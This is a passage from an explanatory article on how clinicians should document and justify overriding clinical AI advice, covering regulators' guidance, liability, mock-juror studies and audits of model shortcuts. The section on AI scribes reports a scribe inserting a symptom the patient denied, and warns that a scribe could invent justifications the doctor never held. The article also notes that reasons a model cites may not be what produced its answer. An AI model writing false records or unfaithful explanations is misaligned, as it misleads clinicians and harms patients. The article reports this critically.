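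In Canada, Alberta's regulator tells physicians to "document how and when AI is used", especially when it informs diagnosis or treatment. CPSA's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Practice* (2025) also asks them to include AI-generated information in the patient's record, which would cover a stored output as well as a note. CPSA states that the document is advice and does not define a standard of practice. Ontario's regulator advised only on AI scribes, which draft notes from a recorded consultation, until October 2025, when it extended its advice to decision support (CPSO Dialogue, 2025).

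The UK's General Medical Council (GMC) has no specific rule on recording an override. Its *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* holds doctors responsible for decisions they make when using AI. It also notes that doctors "must" report incidents in which a medical device, including software, puts or could put someone's safety at risk, a duty that applies after some overrides. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), from the RCGP, the professional body for family doctors, notes that no national guidance is tailored to AI in general practice, though a regulatory framework for healthcare AI was due during 2026.

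None of these texts creates an explicit legal duty to write down the reason for overriding an AI. A hospital can still require its staff to do so, and a general duty to keep complete records may require much of the same information.

### What an override entry should contain

An entry that justifies an override needs five things:

- The AI's recommendation, with the model's version and the time the clinician saw it. Neither the FSMB nor the New Zealand guidance asks for the version, but without it nobody can tell later which model gave the advice.
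- The findings in this patient that weighed against the recommendation. A general distrust of AI isn't a finding.
- Any further check the clinician made, and its result. If there was no time for one, the entry should include that fact.
- The decision, and who made it.
- The follow-up, including what would make the clinician reconsider and who will watch for it.

Tom's doctor could write the following two-part entry. The details are invented.

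> **14:35.** Tom has had sudden left-sided chest pain since 11:00 and is slightly breathless. His pulse is 88 and his oxygen saturation is 97% on room air. I see no collapse on the 14:10 X-ray, but ribs hide the top of the left lung. The AI X-ray tool (version 4.2, opened 14:20) gave "no pneumothorax" with a score of 0.06. According to the hospital's notice of 2 November, this tool may miss a collapse in patients without a chest drain, and Tom has none. His history fits a collapsed lung, so I am not relying on the all-clear. I have ordered a CT scan and explained why to Tom, who agrees. **15:50.** CT shows a small collapse at the top of the left lung, which Dr Shah (radiology) confirms. I am overriding the AI result. Tom is stable and does not need a drain now. He will have a repeat X-ray at 20:00. Nurses should call me, or Dr Lind after 21:00, if he becomes more breathless or his saturation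 falls below 94%. I have reported the missed collapse to the imaging safety team.

A poor entry for the same patient might read:

> 17:30. AI wrong again. It relied on a shortcut and only looks for drains. Overrode it, CT showed small pneumothorax. Monitor.

The diagnosis is the same, and the decision to scan was just as good. But the second entry leaves out the AI's output, the version that produced it, and what the doctor found when she examined Tom. The night staff can't tell from "Monitor" when to repeat the X-ray or what should worry them.

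The doctor also wrote the second entry after the scan, so a reader can't tell whether she had a good reason to order it or was lucky. The 14:35 note would justify the scan even if Tom's lung had turned out to be intact, because it is based on what she knew at the time. Some careful overrides will turn out to be wrong, so a useful test of any override entry is whether it would still justify the decision in that case.

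### Why "the AI relied on a shortcut" usually claims too much

The CT scan proved that the AI was wrong about Tom, but not why. In the earlier example, a sound model missed 20% of collapses as subtle as his, while a model that detected only drains missed every collapse in patients without a drain. That makes the miss five times as likely if the model detects only drains. A doctor who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely should now put the probability that the model detects only drains at 83%. If she had received no warning and started at 10%, she should put it at 36%. Neither figure is proof, and an odd heatmap or a model's written reasoning would add little evidence.

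The FSMB report may lead clinicians to claim more than they know. It says they may not be able to explain a complex algorithm step by step, but still calls for "a reasonable interpretation of how the AI arrived at a particular output". For many systems, clinicians have no reliable way to form such an interpretation. They can use the patient's findings alone to explain why ignoring the output met the standard of care, which the report also requires.

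The observation that raised the suspicion is safer to record than an explanation for it. The observation will still be true if the explanation proves wrong, and other people can check it.

| Claim about the model | Observation to record instead |
|---|---|
| "The AI relied on the chest drain." | "The heatmap marked the chest drain. I see no collapse on the X-ray." |
| "The AI is biased by age." | "Pneumonia score 91. The patient is 86, with no fever, a normal white cell count and clear lungs on my reading." |
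| "The AI ignored the patient's history." | "The AI received the questionnaire only. During the call, the patient described a fall that was not on it." |
| "The AI made up its reasons." | "The AI cited a potassium of 6.1. The latest result in the chart is 4.2, from 08:10 today." |

A clinician can mention a shortcut when someone else has documented it, as the 14:35 note does by citing the hospital's notice, but that notice supports only saying that the tool "may" miss a collapse. Her own suspicion of a shortcut belongs in an incident report, where someone with access to other patients' results can investigate it.

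### Reasons from a drop-down menu

Many systems let clinicians choose an override reason from a menu because typing one takes time. A study led by Karen Nanji, summarised in the trade publication HealthExec, counted 82,889 overridden alerts among 157,483 shown to staff prescribing drugs. If typing a reason took 20 seconds, doing so for every override would have taken about 460 hours.

Menus are quicker, but their quality varies greatly. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, collected the options that 10 US sites offered for overriding a warning that two drugs may interact. They found 177 different reasons. One site offered three and another 100, and many sites listed reasons that had nothing to do with drug interactions. Some options left the problem to another person, although other users often could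 not see which reason the prescriber had chosen. The reason also needs to appear in the note, because the next doctor can't use one that is recorded only in the alert window.

The menu can also affect which reason a clinician records. *Coded entry versus free-text and alert overrides* compared two hospital prescribing systems that used the same database of interactions, one with a menu of reasons and the other with a blank box. Across 15,636 alerts in a year, the reasons chosen from the menu matched those typed at the other site only 46% of the time. Some of the mismatch may reflect differences between the sites' patients and doctors. But a clinician who can't find her reason on a menu has to choose another, and may take the first option if she is in a hurry.

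Typed reasons don't always make a better record, though requiring them may change the decision itself. Prompts that make doctors justify an antibiotic in writing have reduced inappropriate prescribing, but many of the justifications contain too little clinical detail to show whether the decision was sound.

For AI overrides, a short menu plus one typed line is probably the best compromise. The menu could list the usual grounds for an override, such as a fact the model lacked or a wrong input, and the clinician would type the fact itself. Standard categories would also let hospitals compare their overrides. *An Initial Taxonomy of Override Reasons for PC CDS Recommendations* (Boxwala, Correa and colleagues, 2024), prepared for a US government health research agency, provides a first set for decision support in general.

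Software could save more time by filling in the AI's version, its output and the time. In Tom's 14:35 note, that would leave the doctor only two sentences to write about the AI. The rest of the note is what she would record about any patient with chest pain. She would still have to check the automatic text, and the Texas rule explicitly requires that pre-filled fields for history, examination and test results be current and accurate.

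### Reasons written afterwards

In an emergency, the doctor often has no time to record an override until the patient is safe. By then she knows how the case turned out, and may sincerely remember being more certain than she was. Deliberately rewriting the record is a more serious problem, and the audit log may reveal it.

A late entry is acceptable if it is clearly marked as one. The Texas rule requires the date and time of writing and the author's name, and any correction must leave the original text legible. The doctor should also separate what she knew at the time from what she has learned since. She could write, "Late entry, 17:30, about my decision at 14:31. I ordered the CT because of his history and the limited view on the X-ray. The CT result came later, at 15:40."

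### Notes drafted by AI

An AI scribe adds another source of error. Doctors Manitoba reports that a physician reviewing records found details that nobody had discussed during the visit, and in one case the software had added a symptom the patient denied having. The North Carolina Medical Board's *Documentation* (2018), amended in January 2026, makes the licensee responsible for accurate notes, particularly when AI helped produce them.

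Some AI scribes now also suggest diagnoses and treatments, according to *AI Scribes* (2023), an article from the CMPA, the association that defends Canadian doctors in legal cases. If a scribe writes its own suggestion into the draft as the doctor's diagnosis, and the doctor who rejected it signs without noticing, the record won't show her override. The next clinician or model to read the chart may then treat the rejected diagnosis as established.

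An AI scribe can also write a justification that the doctor never had in mind. If prompted to explain why she ordered Tom's CT scan, it could list several medically sound reasons from his chart that were not her reasons, which would make the record false. She should state her reason herself, either aloud during the consultation or by typing it, and use the scribe only to tidy the wording.

### Should following the advice need a reason too?

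When a clinician follows an AI without comment, the notes may not show that an AI was involved. The FSMB report warns that following a recommendation without a rationale "may not be within the standard of care", even if the patient does well. Under the less demanding New Zealand guidance, doctors should note that AI influenced the decision, but need to give reasons only if they reject significant advice or use AI outside usual practice.

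One argument for requiring a reason whether the clinician follows or overrides a recommendation is that a rule covering only overrides makes overriding more work than agreeing. This gives a tired doctor another motive to accept the recommendation, when accepting wrong advice is already a common error in the trials. Such a rule would also leave some errors without a recorded reason. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the final decision was wrong for 150, and in 50 of those cases, a third of the errors, the clinician had followed wrong advice.

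The main objections to explaining every decision are the time it would take and the quality of the notes. At 30 seconds each, explaining the 140 overrides would take 70 minutes, while explaining all 1,000 decisions would take more than eight hours. Most of the extra notes would concern correct advice, and many would probably be a stock phrase such as "agree with AI". Others might repeat the AI's explanation, making it look as if the clinician had reasoned independently.

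Clinicians should already record the findings that support a diagnosis, whether or not it matches an AI's recommendation, and for most accepted recommendations that should be enough. A separate comment is most useful when the AI changed the clinician's mind, because the recommendation is then part of the reason for the decision. A radiologist might write, "I first read this X-ray as clear. The AI marked the upper left lung, and on a second look I can see a faint lung edge there." If she looked again and still saw nothing, she should record that, along with whatever she did to check which reading was correct. Software that prompts clinicians for their own diagnosis before displaying the AI's could identify these cases automatically.

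## Who answers for an override, and how it is judged

When a patient comes to harm after an override, the people who judge the doctor were usually not there. In a US malpractice trial, they are typically jurors without medical training. In Germany, a judge relies heavily on a court-appointed medical expert. Licensing boards and colleagues also form opinions, and these can affect a doctor's career even if nobody sues.

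### What a patient has to prove

Most malpractice claims allege negligence. Patients in both countries generally have to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused their injury (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). A doctor breaches the duty by falling below the standard of care. Courts used to measure this standard mainly by what doctors customarily did, but they now tend to ask what a competent doctor would have done in the circumstances, with the knowledge and resources available.

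Suppose Tom's doctor had accepted the AI's all-clear and sent him home, where his lung collapsed further. She was treating him, so she owed him a duty of care. To prove a breach, his lawyer would point to the hospital's notice that the tool may miss a collapse in patients without a chest drain, and argue that a competent doctor who had read it would have ordered a scan. To prove causation, the lawyer would have to show that a scan would have found the collapse in time to prevent the injury.

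A mistake is not necessarily a breach, because competent doctors also make mistakes. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* notes that this distinction is hard to explain to jurors. Once someone points out an abnormality on an X-ray, even a layperson can see it, and jurors may not believe that a trained radiologist could reasonably have missed it. This is a form of hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was easier to foresee than it was.

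The standard of care also changes over time. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) suggests that it may come to include consulting AI, in which case a doctor who doesn't could be negligent.

### Which decisions can lead to a claim

| | The AI was right | The AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor followed it | The patient gets the right care, so a claim is unlikely. | The patient may come to harm. A court would ask whether a competent doctor would have caught the error. |
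| The doctor overrode it | This is a false override. The patient may come to harm, and the records may show that the doctor had correct advice. | The patient is probably better off, so a claim is unlikely unless the doctor's alternative was also wrong. |

Courts therefore see an unrepresentative sample of overrides. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the clinician overrode the AI 140 times. Ninety of those were false overrides, and in another ten, the AI and the clinician's alternative were both wrong. Any of these 100 could lead to a claim. The other 40 corrected an error, and a lawyer would probably never hear of them.

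Correct care can also end badly. If Tom's doctor had rightly inserted a chest drain but injured him in the process, his lawyer might still ask why she ignored an AI that reported no collapse. Her defence would be that the scan showed a collapsed lung.

### What courts have decided

Courts have ruled on very few cases involving clinical AI. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, cites experts who say that even radiology, where AI is widespread, has few established precedents. Most malpractice cases settle privately, and those that reach court can take years, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

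Lawsuits over earlier imaging technologies also took years to appear. In Cook County, Illinois, the first lawsuits came more than ten years after the introduction of ultrasound, eight years after CT and four years after MRI, according to figures cited in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*.

In an Alabama wrongful-death case involving software that screened for heart abnormalities, the developer was not liable because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors, according to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026). If other courts reason the same way, a developer could avoid liability through a contract clause, and the doctor would answer for the decision whether she followed the software or overrode it.

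The ruling fits an older pattern. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 article on the UK and Ireland, found that courts had seemed reluctant to hold developers of healthcare AI liable. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that US courts are now concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. He was speaking about AI in general, and Bettelheim's article mentions no medical ruling that supports him.

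### Mock jurors and a missed brain bleed

With so few real cases, researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented ones. In 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues at Brown University published the best-known of these experiments in *NEJM AI*. They gave 1,334 US adults a short description of a lawsuit against a radiologist. Of these, 652 read that the radiologist had missed a brain bleed and the patient had suffered irreversible brain damage. The other 682 read that the radiologist had missed a lung cancer and the patient had died.

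Participants answered one question, which Xi and Shroff (2025), in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, quote as "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about the AI. The table shows the share who answered "no", siding with the patient or family, as reported in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

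| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, and 50% of its alarms are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the radiologist overrode an AI that had correctly flagged the abnormality, the share who found against the radiologist was 16.6 percentage points higher than with no AI for the brain bleed, and 13.5 points higher for the cancer. When the AI had also missed the abnormality, the share was close to the figure without AI, and the small differences could be due to chance.

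Participants blamed the radiologist less when they knew the AI's error rate. In the brain bleed case, the share who blamed a radiologist for overriding the alarm fell from 72.9% to 48.8%, slightly below the share when no AI was used. The reductions in the cancer case were much smaller (5.6 and 7.1 points), and with about 136 people in each group, they could be due to chance.

In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that people tend to assume AI "is magic and gets everything perfect", and are more sympathetic to doctors who contradict it once they learn that it makes mistakes. This could explain why the 50% figure helped. It explains the 1% figure less well, because that figure makes the AI look very reliable. Participants may instead have reasoned that if such a good system missed an abnormality, it must have been hard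 to see.

The 50% figure arguably should have counted against the radiologist. If half of an AI's alarms are wrong, a patient it flags has an even chance of a brain bleed before anyone looks at the scan. A radiologist who sees no bleed can lower that estimate, but probably not far enough to dismiss such a dangerous condition without another check. A defence lawyer may win sympathy by citing the figure, but it does not show that the override was reasonable.

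The study is good evidence that an AI's output affects how laypeople assign blame, because the researchers assigned the versions at random and found a similar pattern in two cases. It is less useful for predicting verdicts, because participants answered alone and got far less detail than real jurors, who hear competing experts and deliberate. A 23-point difference in individual answers could therefore become a larger or smaller difference in verdicts.

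### The radiologist was always wrong

The experiment cannot show how jurors would judge a doctor who overrode an AI for a good reason, because the radiologist missed a real abnormality in every version of both cases. The headline on Bettelheim's report of these findings, that doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy, leaves out this limit.

The results could still affect correct overrides, because a doctor doesn't know in advance which of her overrides are correct. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans in which a radiologist sees no bleed, but five of the patients do have one. If she clears all 100, she misses five bleeds, and each could lead to a lawsuit in which the AI's alarm counts against her. If she orders another scan for everyone, 95 patients get a scan they didn't need, but they are unlikely to sue.

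Bernstein told Bettelheim that he worries about this kind of "defensive medicine", which raises costs and makes patients anxious. But missing a bleed can be so much worse than an unneeded scan that scanning all 100 patients is the right decision, and then fear of a lawsuit only pushes the doctor towards it. The fear does harm when it leads her to order tests that the patient's own risk doesn't justify.

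### One reading or two

A follow-up experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, tested whether how the radiologist works affects blame. Its preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, describes a 50-year-old who arrives at an emergency department with acute neurological symptoms. An AI correctly flags the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist finds no bleed. The patient then receives t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and can worsen bleeding, and suffers irreversible brain damage.

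The researchers randomly assigned 282 participants to one of two versions. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it. The radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion in both. Participants sided with the patient more often when the radiologist read the scan once (106 of 142, or 75%) than when the radiologist read it twice (74 of 140, or 53%).

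Penn State says participants were "almost 50% more likely" to side with the patient after a single reading. The actual increase was 41%, or 22 percentage points, which is still large.

The second version made two changes. The radiologist looked at the scan twice and formed an opinion before seeing the AI's result, so participants may have rewarded the extra effort, the independent judgment, or both. The preprint acknowledges this ambiguity. A radiologist who wants the same protection should do both and record her first opinion before opening the AI's result, so that the timestamps support her account.

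A second reading also takes time. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein says each practice has to decide for itself how to trade reading time against legal risk. The experiment did not measure whether patients would benefit. In its scenario, the second reading reduced the blame but did not prevent the injury, and in the trials where the AI gave wrong advice, that advice still misled clinicians who had reviewed the case before seeing it.

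### Overriding an AI to give standard care

The closest test of a justified override is an experiment about a drug dose. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults about a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice. Tacconelli and colleagues have since repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults and extended it to 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians represented the experts whose opinions often decide malpractice cases in Germany.

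Participants read about Ella, a patient with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a nonstandard one, and the doctor either followed the recommendation or gave the other dose. In every version, the doctor's choice harmed Ella, and participants knew this. They rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

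The table groups the average ratings by the dose Ella received.

| Who rated the doctor | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI overridden | Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | Nonstandard dose, AI overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

US adults rated the same dose 0.42 points lower when the doctor had overridden the AI to give it, whether or not the dose was standard. Among German physicians, the difference was clear only for the nonstandard dose, which they rated 0.76 points lower after an override.

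A doctor, however, has to choose between doses after the AI has made its recommendation. If the AI recommends the standard dose, overriding it also means departing from usual practice, and all three groups rated this significantly lower than accepting the advice. If the AI recommends a nonstandard dose, the doctor can override it by giving standard care, which no group rated significantly differently from accepting the advice.

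This is fairly reassuring for a doctor who overrides an unusual recommendation in favour of accepted practice. The researchers could only rule out a difference of about half a standard deviation, or roughly 0.8 points on this scale, so a small penalty remains possible. They also excluded nearly half of the US adults they recruited, for failing attention checks or not finishing the survey.

In this experiment, US adults and German physicians judged a nonstandard dose more reasonable when the AI supported it. This goes against an influential prediction by legal scholars that doctors would avoid following an AI that recommended nonstandard treatment, because the law favours standard care.

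Even the lowest average rating, 4.73, was above the middle of the scale, so participants tended to agree that a careful doctor could have made the decision. In the radiology experiments, however, most mock jurors found against a doctor who had overridden an alarm. The wording of the question may explain part of the difference, and people may also forgive a dosing judgment more readily than a missed bleed.

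None of these experiments varied the reason the doctor gave for the override, so they don't show how much a good entry in the record would help. A direct test would give two groups of jurors the same false override with different notes. One note would list the findings that weighed against the AI, like the 14:35 entry about Tom, and the other would read only "AI wrong again". If the first note reduced blame, hospitals would have a strong reason to give doctors time to write notes like it.

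### How colleagues judge doctors who use AI

Doctors may lose colleagues' respect for relying on an AI, even though jurors may blame them for overriding one. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025), 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins hospitals in Baltimore read about a doctor recommending a new drug for a patient with diabetes. Depending on the version, the doctor used no AI, based the decision mainly on generative AI, or used it only to verify a decision already made.

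| Average rating | No AI | AI to verify | AI as main tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical skill (1 to 7) | 5.93 | 4.99 | 3.79 |
| Competence (1 to 7) | 5.99 | 4.94 | 3.71 |
| Patient's overall experience (1 to 5 stars) | 4.48 | 3.72 | 3.08 |

The clinicians rated generative AI as somewhat useful for making accurate assessments (4.30 out of 7), and a version customised for their institution as more useful (4.96). But they gave lower ratings to a doctor who used generative AI, even for verification.

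The survey dates from August and September 2024, and attitudes may have changed as AI has become more common. The researchers invited about 4,000 people, and those who replied may have had unusually strong views. The study shows that visible reliance on AI can damage a doctor's reputation, but its scenarios did not involve a disagreement with the AI, so it does not show that colleagues admire doctors who override it.

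The German physicians in the chemotherapy experiment did not seem to share this distaste, since they gave their highest ratings to doctors who accepted the AI's advice. But they were rating whether a decision was reasonable, and a decision can be reasonable without showing much skill.

In two separate studies, colleagues and mock jurors viewed a doctor more favourably if she had formed her own opinion before consulting the AI. This can help hospitals decide when to display a recommendation, although the studies measured different things.

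### Do doctors need superhuman judgment?

Johns Hopkins researchers argue in *JAMA Health Forum* (2025) that doctors who work with AI are expected to have superhuman calibration, trusting the AI exactly when it is right, distrusting it when it is wrong, and taking the blame for misjudging it in either direction. In a passage quoted by Bettelheim, they write that people think the operator controls the technology, so "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator". They add that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, regulators or the health systems that adopted the AI.

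The evidence on overrides supports much of this argument. The studies of rejected advice showed that even specialists often override correct recommendations. When an AI's error comes from a shortcut, the doctor often cannot see what the model relied on.

The law is less demanding than the article's argument might suggest. The test is whether a competent doctor could have made the same decision, and a competent doctor will sometimes be wrong about an AI. But jurors apply this test after learning that the patient was harmed and the AI was right. An entry written before the outcome is the doctor's best protection against that hindsight.

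### Who should bear the responsibility

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, wants to move some of the liability away from doctors. In October 2026 it published a framework that gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities. The AMA argues that physicians shouldn't have to stand between AI and patient harm when much of the AI's development and deployment is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The framework also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). These clauses can make one party pay the other's legal costs and damages.

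In November the AMA went further and called for state and federal laws to protect physicians when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA wants that organisation held responsible for harmful errors. One of its examples is a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results, which the physician may be unable to verify.

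This protection would help a doctor who followed wrong advice much more than one who overrode correct advice. The second doctor would presumably remain liable, because the AI worked and her own decision caused the harm. That would give doctors a further reason to follow an AI they doubted. Lawmakers could reduce this effect by also protecting overrides that a doctor based on specific findings and recorded at the time, but the AMA's policy, as Bettelheim describes it, does not mention overrides.

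Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring how well the systems perform, since a hospital can't easily identify flaws in a "black box". This is a fair point about a model's internal workings, but a hospital chooses which product to buy and how much time its doctors have to check the output. It also holds the patient records that would reveal local errors.

AdvaMed, which represents medical device makers, has focused on regulation. It wants the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to keep evaluating devices that use generative AI as it does now, and to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. The developer in the Alabama case went further and left the final decision to doctors in its contract. A developer that leaves the decision to doctors should at least tell them where its product tends to fail, because otherwise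 they have little to base the decision on.

Doctors are divided over legal responsibility for harm involving AI. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents expected radiologists to take responsibility, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

For patients, the main problem is proof. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a 2025 review, explains that when nobody can tell how a model reached its output, it is hard to establish what caused an error. A patient can show a jury a bleed that the radiologist missed, but proving that a developer trained its model badly requires technical experts and access to the developer's data. If a new law protected doctors without making it easier to bring claims against companies, some injured patients could have nobody they could successfully sue. The AMA's demands for insurance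 and disclosure would help, but a company's insurance pays out only if the patient can establish a claim.

A more radical proposal would make the AI company a healthcare provider. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a US policy group, under which states would license companies to treat patients through AI, in some cases without human supervision. The company would have a provider's relationship with its patients and would keep its licence only if its AI performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". Earlier versions failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026. The bill would make clear whom patients could sue, but no clinician would be there to override the AI when it worked unsupervised.

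### Rules that assume a clinician can check the advice

Several regulations depend on clinicians being able to recognise bad advice. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendations themselves. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on how it applies this test. It relaxed its approach to some software that offers a single recommendation, provided only one option is clinically appropriate, but kept the independent review condition.

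Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for the exemption, so the tool that analysed Tom's X-ray would count as a device. The exemption matters more for software that works with text and records. A drug alert, for example, can easily meet the condition if it shows the rule it applied.

A language model's advice is harder to review. A clinician can check the facts and guidelines it cites, but the tests with planted hints showed that those may not be what produced the answer. She can often review the "basis" for a recommendation if that means the medical case for it, but usually not if it means what the model relied on, so she wouldn't notice if the model had used a shortcut.

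The AMA seems to recognise part of this problem. In June 2026 it adopted a policy that decision-support tools should give physicians information they can "understand, evaluate, and trust", and it plans to work on standards for validation and explainability. Validation is likely to protect patients better than explainability, because explanations often leave out the shortcut a model used.

A US anti-discrimination rule rests on a similar assumption. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, and a 2024 rule applied it to tools that support decisions about care. Since May 2025, the rule has required covered hospitals and practices to look for tools that use inputs such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The AMA opposed the original proposal and says the final rule requires physicians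 to make "reasonable efforts". The AMA's *For health AI to work, physicians and patients have to trust it* calls the final rule significantly more permissive than the proposal, but still objects to new duties and possible penalties for physicians.

The AMA's objection is strong if the rule expects a doctor to notice discrimination while treating a patient, because she sees only one of the tool's answers at a time. The duty is more realistic for a hospital, which can ask the developer for results by group and test the tool on its own patients. But a search for tools that use race as an input would miss an image model that infers race from the X-ray, as the networks Gichoya and colleagues tested could. The general ban on discrimination would still apply to such a model, but the people responsible might not know they needed to check it.

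Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices, so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output, and disregard or override that output. They should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output.

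These duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, they would begin in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028.

The Act is right to mention automation bias, but making clinicians aware of it is a weak safeguard. In the trials of wrong advice, clinicians were free to reject the AI's output, yet even those trained to evaluate it critically did worse when it contained errors. Doctors need a reason to doubt the output before an override button can help them.

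Article 26 of the Act may therefore do more for patients. It requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital could hardly claim to meet that duty if it gave a radiologist no time for a second look, or didn't tell her that it knew the tool missed collapsed lungs in patients without drains.

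## Finding a shortcut across many patients

The missed collapse on Tom's X-ray did not establish whether the model detects collapsed lungs or only chest drains. His hospital can investigate by comparing the model's errors in patients with and without a drain, then altering only the drain in the X-ray image to see whether the output changes.

### Comparing patients with and without the cue

The team first has to define the cue precisely enough that two people looking at the same X-ray would agree on whether it is there. "A chest drain is visible" is a more precise definition than "the patient looks very ill", which is too vague to use. The team should also choose the cue before seeing the results. If it tests 20 irrelevant cues at the usual 5% threshold, it can expect about one of them to look significant by chance.

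The team then collects patients whose diagnosis someone confirmed without the AI, for example on a CT scan. Suppose it finds 100 patients with a collapsed lung and a drain, and 100 with a collapsed lung and no drain. The model detects 95 of the first group and 70 of the second. Its sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease that it detects, is therefore 95% with a drain and 70% without. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is:

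(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

This gives 25 ± 10 percentage points, or about 15 to 35, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. With 10 patients in each group, the same gap would have an interval from about −6 to 56, which includes zero.

These numbers must count patients, not images, because the team learns much less from ten X-rays of one person in intensive care than from X-rays of ten people. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (Reinke, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar problem in surgical videos, where ignoring the structure of the data can understate uncertainty and hide serious failures.

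Even a clear gap doesn't prove that the model uses the drain. Doctors are more likely to insert drains for large collapses, which are also easier to see. The next table shows a hypothetical model that ignores drains and detects every large collapse and half of the subtle ones.

| | Large collapses detected | Subtle collapses detected | Total detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain | 90 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 95 of 100 |
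| No drain | 40 of 40 | 30 of 60 | 70 of 100 |

This model produces the same 25-point gap without any shortcut. The team should therefore compare patients whose collapses are similar in size. It should also check patients who have no collapse but have a drain for another reason, such as fluid around the lung. More false alarms in these patients would suggest that the model is relying on the drain, since the size of a collapse can't explain them.

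Changing the cue gives stronger evidence. The team could erase the drain from the 100 X-rays that show one and run the model again. If it now detects 72 collapses instead of 95, the edit removed at least 23 detections. To check whether erasing any part of the image would have the same effect, the team could erase a strip of the same size elsewhere in each original X-ray. If the model still detects 94, the loss of the drain probably caused the drop.

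### An audit of five melanoma systems

Software can erase a tube fairly easily, but many cues are harder to isolate, and a team may not know which cue to test. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used generated images to search for cues without specifying them in advance. They audited five systems that distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions that look like it. These were two smartphone apps for the public, two systems from academic research, and a smaller version of the winner of a 2020 competition. Some other developers declined to share their models.

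For each system, the team trained a generator, a model that redraws images. From one photograph, the generator made a version that the system would classify as benign and another that it would classify as malignant. The training rewarded images that looked real, stayed close to the original and produced the intended classification. The team also changed an earlier method so that training didn't reward the generator for altering details that didn't affect the classification.

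Two dermatologists, each with six years' experience, examined 960 pairs of images, one pair for each of 192 photographs and five systems. About half of the photographs were taken with a dermatoscope, an instrument that magnifies the skin, and the rest with ordinary cameras. The dermatologists did not know which system a pair belonged to or which image that system had classified as malignant. They chose the image that looked more like melanoma, then listed the differences in their own words. After the first 100 pairs, the team turned these descriptions into a menu, but the dermatologists could still add new ones.

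| What differed | Effect on the systems | Do dermatologists use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Towards melanoma, except in one system on dermatoscope images | Yes |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually towards melanoma | Yes |
| Hair on the surrounding skin | Usually towards benign on dermatoscope images, sometimes towards melanoma on ordinary photographs | Not an established sign |
| Pinker surrounding skin | Towards benign or melanoma, depending on the system | Not an established sign |

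A darker lesion was the most common difference for every system in the table except one trained only on ordinary photographs, so the systems did use real medical signs. The pink tint often covered the whole image, which suggested that lighting or camera settings were affecting the diagnosis.

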